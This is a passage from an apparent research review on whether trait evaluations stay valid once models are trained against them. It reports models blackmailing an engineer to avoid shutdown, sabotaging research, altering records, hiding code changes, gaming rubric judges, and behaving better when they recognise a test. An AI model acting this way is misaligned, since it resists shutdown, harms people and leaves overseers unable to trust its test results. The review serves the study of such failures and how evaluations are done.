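Even with the strong judge, the trained medical model was not clearly better than the untrained one. A panel of three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

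The rubrics may explain the difference. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% went to criteria about errors or content to avoid. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, so they can't say that the balance caused the decline.

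The judges without the rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. This is a reasonable medical standard, but it counts against the style that training had produced, so it may have favoured the untrained model. Each setting also had only one training run.

A later experiment on medical consultations makes the result more convincing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28, at both model sizes and in every training run. Without a rubric, judges from two model families preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a loss, but a smaller one. If this holds for traits,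 checking a sycophancy result with a judge from the training judge's family would understate how much training had inflated it.

A sycophancy rubric probably has the opposite imbalance, because it mostly penalises what an answer includes. The easiest way to lower the score may then be to say less. Training might produce shorter, colder or vaguer answers instead of longer ones, as with the empty answer that earned 0.60. None of these experiments tested this, but a team could check by tracking answer length and usefulness along with the trait score.

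Different forms of sycophancy can also change separately during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tracks several forms through the training of open models. Validation of the user and indirectness rose sharply in every model family after fine-tuning on example answers. Accepting the user's framing of a question was already common in the base models and stayed common in most of them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar split during reinforcement learning on a general preference score. Feedback on users' work became more biased and answers gave way to users' beliefs more often, while repetition of users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

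Neither experiment rewarded low sycophancy, but *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a similar effect in rubric training, where particular dimensions of answers decline systematically. A single average can hide this. If opening praise falls by 60 points, deference to false claims rises by 10, and the rubric weights them equally, the average still falls by 25. One remedy is to repair defects in the generated rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does.

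### When the reference score peaks and falls

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported that training against a learned reward model first raises the true reward, measured by a separate reference model, and then lowers it. Rubric rewards produce the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on unseen prompts from a difficult part of HealthBench. The training judge and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers.

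The reference score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The reference score fell further on science questions, losing more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

A reference judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but its scores would not fall while the other judge's rose. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on how the gap between the judges changes instead of its size. A judge whose errors depend on the style of the answers could still produce this pattern, because training changes the style. When they examined the answers, they found that those from late in training often consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which makes a real loss of quality more likely.

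Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random set of criteria from the reward at each step but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is absent. The table shows average scores over steps 400–600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

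| Measure | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average reference score late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap between the two judges | 40.3 points | 38.4 points | 37.2 points | 29.5 points |

Dropout recovered about two points on medical questions and seven on science questions. It slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout barely raised the peak, so a team with a reference judge could do about as well on medical questions by stopping near step 240. Teams often lack that option because the stronger reference judge is expensive, and here it cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

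The medical gain may be partly noise. In the 4-billion-parameter version, two runs that dropped half the criteria averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Almost every other setting had a single run. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is larger than the gap between those two runs, but it also comes from one run per setting. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

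Dropout would need adapting for a trait evaluation, because a typical trait judge gives a single overall score and has no separate criteria to drop. A team could ask the judge to score praise, deference and omitted criticism separately, but criteria written from one trait description may overlap. If two criteria both penalise praise and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late reference score by another 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science questions in the largest model. Neither form of dropout can add a missing criterion. If the rubric never mentions deference, a model that politely gives in to the user will score well on every subset of the criteria.

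### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's preferences a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known preference to the reward. They call their test environment CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second checks for a feature such as self-praise:

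$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two datasets with each of four added preferences, and with none as a control. If a run with an added preference does worse than the control, that preference is the likely cause.

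Reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching improvement in quality, appeared in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The last column gives the score on a separate benchmark for each task.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
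|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None (control) | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | A set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None (control) | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
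| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Every biased run did worse than its control. On health questions, the model rewarded for self-praise even fell below the untrained model's 42.8. This is the clearest causal evidence that a fault in the judge can make a model worse at the task. The bonus of 0.5 was large, though, given that the team counted an answer as successful when its clean score was above 0.5. A real judge's preferences are probably weaker and more mixed.

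Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. In those cases, training on the real task also made the feature more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related theoretical result: training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. Training to suppress a trait could have a similar weakness. If candid answers often begin with "I disagree" and the judge scores the phrase too highly, we would expect the model to learn to use it early. It might open with the phrase and still accept the user's conclusion.

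Self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge in both datasets, yet it led to the lowest scores. A short trial run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will also be free of it. Hacking may also have needed more time to emerge in the two settings where it was absent, blessing phrases in instruction following and a set format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the model to discover.

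A general benchmark did not always show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the instruction-following model rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5, above the control at 8.5 and the untrained model at 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may score some of the same habits highly. A sycophancy check with a new judge could also miss the problem if that judge, like the one used in training, rates a blunt tone as candour.

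### Sycophancy scores as a reward

A few developers and researchers have included sycophancy itself in the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes training a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations. The researchers then combined the probe's score, weighted by $\lambda$, with the ordinary reward and optimised answers against the result. After this optimisation, a low probe score isn't independent evidence of success, for the same reason that projection can't confirm a steering vector's effect. *Anatomy of Post-Training*'s use of trait vectors in the reward has the same limitation.

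In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good before release and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It believes that new reward signals, including user feedback, had weakened the main reward signal that was holding sycophancy in check. The case shows how a change in the reward can affect a trait without existing tests detecting it, although it did not involve reusing a sycophancy test.

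The most direct case is GPT-5. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use. It states that this score "was used as a reward signal in training". The card reports two kinds of measurement:

| Model | Offline sycophancy score | Change in live prevalence compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
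| GPT-5 main model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| GPT-5 thinking model | 0.040 | Not reported |

In the offline test, which used a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the main model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. The live figures come from a random sample of answers in early tests with real users. If training had fitted only the offline messages, we would expect a smaller fall in live use, but it was slightly larger. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the fixed set.

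The live test does not rule out errors in the scoring. OpenAI does not say whether the grader that supplied the reward also scored the offline and live answers. If it did, and it missed polite deference, the model could have learned to defer politely and all three results would still look good. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and reports no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy reward, so its figures can't be used to separate the effect of that reward from the effect of other changes between the two models.

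## Traits that disappear on the test and remain elsewhere

When a trait score is near zero, the intervention may have removed the trait, made it rarer in every situation, or made it conditional, so that it is absent on standard items but appears when the prompt contains certain cues. The invented figures below show how often a model gives sycophantic answers in each case. In this example, the cue is a request to answer in a company's report template, and 5% of real conversations contain it.

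| | Before | Removed | Rarer everywhere | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard items | 20% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Conversations with the cue | 20% | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| All real conversations | 20% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The standard items can't distinguish a conditional trait from one that is gone. The conditional model also scores better on them than the model that became less sycophantic everywhere, and it is in fact less sycophantic on average in real use. But a company that uses the template in every request would get sycophantic answers 40% of the time, twice as often as before.

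More items of the same kind may not help. If 5% of a generator's questions contained the cue, a set of twenty would still lack it 36% of the time. A set of any size will lack the cue if the generator never produces questions that include it.

### Training on scenarios built like the test

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in honeypot tests. In the best-known test, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of training against this behaviour, beginning with training on scenarios like the test.

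The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same format and kind of situation as the tests. In each, an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers to these scenarios and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

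| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers filtered by a judge | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |

For the first dataset, a judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant had not shown the behaviour the scenario was designed to elicit. Training on about 10,000 examples of correct behaviour in very similar scenarios lowered the rate by only 7 points. Filtering by a reward model's score worked even less well.

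To improve the answers, the team added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude was writing them, then deleted it before training. The best instruction was to oppose deception, argue openly against rules it found unjust, and leave final decisions to humans. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethical problem, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the opportunity to misbehave. The results were similar when the team cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

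Misaligned actions on the honeypots fell by about 95%. The team also ran an automated alignment assessment that covers a broader range of failures, which they had held out from this training. Kutasov and colleagues state that training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on the held-out measures. Elsewhere they write that such training does not "substantially" reduce misalignment in general, which leaves room for a small gain. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, also reports no improvement on the held-out assessment.

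If the assessment measured the same trait as the honeypots, nearly all of the apparent suppression would be inflation. But the assessment covers more, so the training may instead have stopped blackmail and sabotage everywhere and left unrelated faults alone. Anthropic treats the honeypots as a sample of a much wider failure, and the held-out result is the relevant measure for that purpose. Testing for blackmail alone would require a different check, such as new blackmail scenarios that do not resemble the old ones.

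Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had some of this test-like training. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from the training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on those scenarios. This agrees with the experiment but adds only modest support, because the models also differed in many other ways.

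Agents still misbehave in other scenarios, even though the original ones have been solved. In a follow-up, Anthropic searched a broad range of simulated deployments and reported agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy, none of which a blackmail test would detect.

### Training on advice instead

The team's most efficient dataset looked quite different from the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. The assistant has no tools and takes no action, whereas in the honeypots it must choose its own actions.

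Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered misaligned actions to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did best in the overall misalignment category of an older version of the held-out assessment. Low honeypot scores can therefore occur with or without broader improvement, and the score alone would not have shown which of the two models had improved more broadly.

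The team's experiments suggest that the quality of the answers helped the advice generalise at least as much as its difference from the test did. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the same kind of advice reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 19%. The post describes no such rewriting for the test-like scenarios, so the comparison changed both the situations and the quality of the answers. Applying the same rewriting to the test-like answers would separate the two effects.

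The honeypots were not fully independent of the advice dataset either, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and compared them using the honeypot results. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be explained by luck in picking the best version, but a difference between 1% and 2% could easily be luck, and the team treats it that way.

Optimising against a benchmark can also produce gains that carry over to other tests. Anthropic built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 that propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour, check its score on safety benchmarks and try again. The methods they found also worked on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits, so at least part of the improvement was real even though the search reused the same benchmarks. This may be because the automated researchers were searching for general training methods,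 which are less able to fit individual test scenarios than a dataset of near-copies is.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

The held-out assessment in Anthropic's experiment shows that a problem remained but not which situations trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* identifies such situations by deliberately adding cues. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too.

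The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then sampled 100 answers per question. They asked the questions both in the usual way and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

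| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the template, the models gave the same kinds of egregious answers that emergent misalignment normally produces. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no such answers with the template, so the template itself does not cause misalignment.

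Even when the prompt contained the cue, the average could hide a drop on a single question. On a question offering the model one wish, misaligned answers became less common at some higher shares of insecure code, although the average rate over all eight questions kept rising. The researchers checked this by training six models at each of three mixtures, and the difference was too large to be noise.

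A second experiment used a subject as the cue instead of a format. The researchers made a dataset in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then gave the same questions a maritime setting. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These rates are much lower than those for code, but the matched pairs of questions make the trigger easy to identify.

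A third experiment is more encouraging for developers. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the template. The paper emphasises that the second rate is ten times the first, but it amounts to only about ten answers in 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. Compared with the 22.3% from mixed training, this looks more like a trait that has become rare everywhere, with a small remainder that depends on the template.

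Nobody had tuned any of these datasets to lower the score on the eight questions. The experiments therefore show that a fixed set of questions can miss a conditional trait, but not that reusing the questions causes one. Reuse could still make the problem worse. If a team had used the standard questions to decide how much insecure code to allow in its training data, every mixture up to 90% would have passed for GPT-4o, because the score hardly changed while misalignment when the cue was present rose to 25%.

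*Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to reuse because the safety training and one of the tests shared a format. The experiment started with models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. If a generated trait evaluation consists of short questions, reusing it as a target could likewise remove sycophancy from short answers but leave it in place when the model reviews a colleague's code or writes a report.

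A cue as small as the AI's name can affect whether a trait appears. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model had learned its safety training as behavior specific to the character called Claude, and that under another name it behaved like the AIs in stories from its pretraining data.

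The team that suppressed the trait is in the best position to look for a conditional version, because it knows which templates, subjects and prompts its training data contained. With that knowledge, it can guess many of the cues, as these researchers did, though an outside evaluator usually can't.

### A fixed training prompt can lower the score on its own

Inoculation prompting trains a model with a prompt that requests the unwanted trait, then tests it without that prompt. A lower score may mean that the model did not learn the trait in general, or that it learned to show the trait only when the prompt is there.

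*Conditional misalignment* includes a case of the second outcome. The training data mixed 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that used the same unusual formatting as those 90. To inoculate the model, the researchers trained it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested with no system prompt, but did so almost every time when the training prompt was restored.

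Other prompts brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results differed widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt worked much better, so the figures show what can happen rather than typical rates. For models inoculated against insecure code, the triggers included the harmless instruction to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI".

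Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, asked whether an inoculation prompt needs to mention the trait. They trained models with irrelevant fixed prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, then tested them without those prompts. They call the suspected effect conditionalization, in which the model associates what it learns with whatever pattern the training prompts share.

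Irrelevant prompts lowered at least some of the trained traits in five of the seven setups, which included bad medical advice, insecure code and toxic arguments. In a sixth, which taught models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better. The seventh gave no clear result. In the insecure-code setup, using a different neutral system prompt at test time than in training noticeably reduced broad misalignment.

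A control with an irrelevant prompt can separate this effect from the effect of what the prompt asks for. Let $S(a,b)$ be the trait score of a model trained with prompt $a$ and tested with prompt $b$. Write $n$ for a neutral prompt, $p$ for the inoculation prompt and $q$ for an irrelevant one. Then

$$S(n,n) - S(p,n) = \underbrace{S(n,n) - S(q,n)}_{\text{change of prompt}} + \underbrace{S(q,n) - S(p,n)}_{\text{content of the prompt}}$$

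If the three scores are 60 with the neutral prompt throughout, 45 after training with the irrelevant prompt and 15 after inoculation, the score falls by 45 points in total. Changing the prompt alone explains 15 of those points. A reliable estimate needs more than one irrelevant prompt, because Riché and nielsrolf found that some irrelevant prompts had a strong effect and others almost none.

The researchers also tried replacing the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model had no fixed text to attach the trait to. In one setup, models were learning to answer in French and to be playful, but the researchers wanted to keep only the French. A fixed prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. With reworded prompts, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. In most other setups, the unwanted trait returned along with the wanted one.

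These were small experiments, with one training run per data point. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that irrelevant changes to the training prompts had a much smaller effect than prompts requesting the unwanted behaviour. Riché and nielsrolf themselves believe that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds. The dispute is about how much of a given reduction comes from the change of prompt, which seems to vary a good deal between setups.

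Preventative steering may have the same weakness, because its vector is also removed before the test. A model could learn to show the trait only when the vector is shifting its activations. The natural control is to train with a random vector of the same size and remove that before the test too. In the persona-steering run described earlier, the random vector lowered broad misalignment, as conditionalization would predict, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single run.

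### Fading with distance from the training data

The effect of training can weaken gradually as the test becomes less like the training data, so a conditional trait need not have a sharp trigger. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an unusually clear example, because it includes results for the same models on several tests that vary in how closely they resemble the training data.

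The experiment used a model similar to o4-mini and added a training stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and reasoning training. One copy trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in some situation, another trained on 230,000 about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training that might hide differences between them.

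| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article questions | Starting points for writing the documents | Clear differences in the expected order |
| Textbook questions | Same two-choice format, different source | Same order, smaller differences |
| Chat tests | Varied prompts, including conversations based on real traffic | Similar scores for both kinds of documents on most tests |
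| Agentic tests | Impossible coding tasks and opportunities to scheme | No significant difference on average |

The article questions were used both to generate the training documents and to test the result. A team that ran only this test would have reported that documents about well-behaved AIs make a model more aligned. On the chat tests, models trained on documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs scored as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On one synthetic benchmark about human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which would help it learn good behaviour in later training.

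Anthropic's experiments with synthetic documents were more successful. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the honeypots, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's documents all described AIs facing a choice in similar scenarios, while Anthropic's imitated blog posts, podcasts and many other kinds of text. Anthropic also trained the models on conversations afterward and, in some runs, used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The amount of text does not explain the difference between the companies' results, because one of Anthropic's collections had about 300 million tokens and OpenAI's had 340 million.

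Blackmail was also one of the two chat tests in OpenAI's experiment where the kind of document mattered, and documents about well-behaved AIs helped on it. The two companies' results therefore conflict less than they first appear. But a good result on blackmail is weak evidence about other failures. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow when it learns to exploit its reward. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not claim that their methods reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit its reward.

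OpenAI did not control for whether its models recognised the tests. If midtraining made them better at recognising tests, some of the higher alignment scores would reflect that ability rather than better behaviour in general.

### Whether test-like training teaches models to recognise tests

Training on thousands of scenarios built like a test could plausibly make a model better at recognising that test. The scenarios share a structure, and the right answer is always to decline an opportunity to misbehave. The model could learn to behave well whenever it sees that structure, which is conditionalization applied to good behaviour. It could learn this without a concept of a test, but if it has one, the training might strengthen the association between that concept and the structure.

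Anthropic's documents give some support to this. Both released models with test-like training readily recognised the honeypots. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model, like Sonnet 4.5, often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic expected the model to recognise the scenarios even when it didn't say so, because the whole suite consisted of variants of three stories.

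Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that such remarks became more frequent during training, and that the model's internal representations of a scenario as artificial grew stronger. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research also found the model better than earlier ones at recognising its situation.

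Other evidence suggests that test-like training is at most one cause. The same system card proposes that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, before most of the increase. It cites the UK institute's finding that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked directly. If so, training may mainly have made the model more likely to mention being tested. In external tests of research sabotage, a preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at telling tests from real use when asked.

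Recognition of tests has also continued to rise. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models. A month earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had written that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had ever trained on the test-like scenarios. Unless Anthropic went back to using them, something else must have raised recognition in Sonnet 5. Models generally get better at reading context as they improve, which may be enough to explain the increase.

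None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the scenarios, because successive models also differ in size, data and much else. A direct test would train one copy of a model on test-like scenarios and another on advice until both had the same honeypot score, then compare how well they recognise new tests.

Whatever causes recognition, it can lower a trait score without any change in how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

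$$r = a\, r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\, r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises the test and in 10% when it doesn't. If recognition rises from 20% to 80% of runs, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%. Evaluators would report that misbehaviour had dropped by two thirds, although both underlying rates stayed the same.

Anthropic observed that models rarely act harmfully after saying that they are being tested, so its tests may understate how often models would do harm in realistic conditions. Dropping the runs in which the model mentions the test may not fully correct for this, because the model may suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic warns of this possibility, and for this reason it also examined the model's internal activations.

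The size of that effect is uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that recognising the tests is not the main reason the model scored better, since its behaviour also improved on test prompts that were indistinguishable from a real user's. Anthropic says of Sonnet 5 that recognition has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

The sycophancy results for Sonnet 4.5 fit Mowshowitz's argument fairly well. Anthropic used four sets of generated questions and a smaller handwritten set about users with delusions or severe mental illness. The model did much better than its predecessors on both kinds of question, and better in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Agreement between three such different tests suggests that sycophancy became rarer across many situations. A user praising their own bad business idea is also harder to recognize as a test than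 a staged murder.

The same audit found a fault that a sycophancy score would not show. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, Sonnet 4.5 replied that the true figure was 25–40%. In another version of the conversation, the user claimed 70% and the model gave 5–25%.

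## Whether a trait evaluation should ever be a training target

Training on scenarios like the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores without improving the held-out assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. The same argument applies to any trait evaluation and has three steps:

1. A low trait score is evidence that the trait is gone only if a model that still had the trait would be unlikely to get one.
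2. Optimising a model against the evaluation makes a low score likely whether or not the trait is gone.
3. A low score therefore proves less after such optimisation than it would have proved without it.

### How much a low score proves

Let $G$ mean that the trait is gone, $T$ that it is still there, and $L$ that the model gets a low score. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the trait is gone after a low score:

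$$\frac{P(G \mid L)}{P(T \mid L)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(L \mid G)}{P(L \mid T)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. In this invented example, a developer at first thinks there is a 50% chance that the trait is gone.

| | Test kept out of training | Test used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low score if the trait is gone | 0.90 | 0.95 |
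| Chance of a low score if it is still there | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.4 |
| Confidence that the trait is gone after a low score | 90% | 58% |
| Confidence that the trait is gone after a high score | 10% | 14% |

Once a model has been optimised against a trait evaluation, a low score is little better than chance at showing that the trait is absent. A high score is still informative, because a model that fails a test it was trained on very probably still has the trait. A reused evaluation is therefore still worth running, but mainly to catch failures.

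*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) explains the difference with an analogy. Someone looking for a French speaker could ask passers-by to translate a phrase until one succeeds, and that person probably speaks French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French, the first passer-by will look up the translation, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else. Similarly, a developer can use a test to choose among finished models without destroying the test's value, but training against the test gives the model a chance to adapt to it.

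The 58% figure applies only if training had no effect on the trait itself. In practice, training may well remove the trait some of the time. If training against the test made the chance that the trait was gone 80% instead of 50%, a low score afterwards would justify 84% confidence that it was gone. To reach 90%, the training would have to remove the trait in about 87% of cases, and the developer would need some other evidence that it does.

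### When the test covers the whole behaviour

For some narrow behaviours, the second step of the argument fails. Suppose adding a particular string of characters to a harmful request makes a model comply. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, then tests it by adding the string to many new ones. This test covers nearly everything the developer wants to know about that jailbreak, and a model that was still vulnerable to the string would be very unlikely to pass. The habit of mentioning goblins is similar, because a text search can count every mention.

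Sycophancy can appear in almost any conversation, so a team that has trained and tested a model only on questions about business plans can't assume its result holds for medical advice or code review.

Even a narrow fix can teach a model to refuse every request containing the string, including harmless ones, so the developer also needs to test what the model still agrees to do.

### Optimising several tests at once

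A model may find a trick that passes one sycophancy test, but a trick that passes several tests with different sources, formats and scorers is harder to find. If the tests vary enough, losing the sycophancy may be the easiest way to do well on all of them. This is probably the best objection to the second step, and the main evidence for it comes from Anthropic's automated researchers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, each in an open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising for but never saw the questions. A monitor read their code and rejected any method that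 used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's answers.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks to optimise. For benchmark $b$, let $s_b$ be the trained model's score, $s_b^0$ the untrained model's score and 1 a perfect score. The share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over the $n$ benchmarks, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. A method gets zero overall if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on a test of feedback and 33% on a test of social sycophancy, but its overall score was 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third benchmark. An ordinary average would have been about 36% and would have hidden how little one part of the trait had changed.

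The researchers kept two further measures from the agents:

- **A hidden benchmark** tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. For sycophancy, users pressed a false assumption over several turns. The researchers used this benchmark to choose one method from among the leaders.
- **An open-ended audit** served as the final test. In Petri, an auditing tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, held conversations of one, three or five turns with the model, and rated its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody used these ratings to choose a method in the main experiments.

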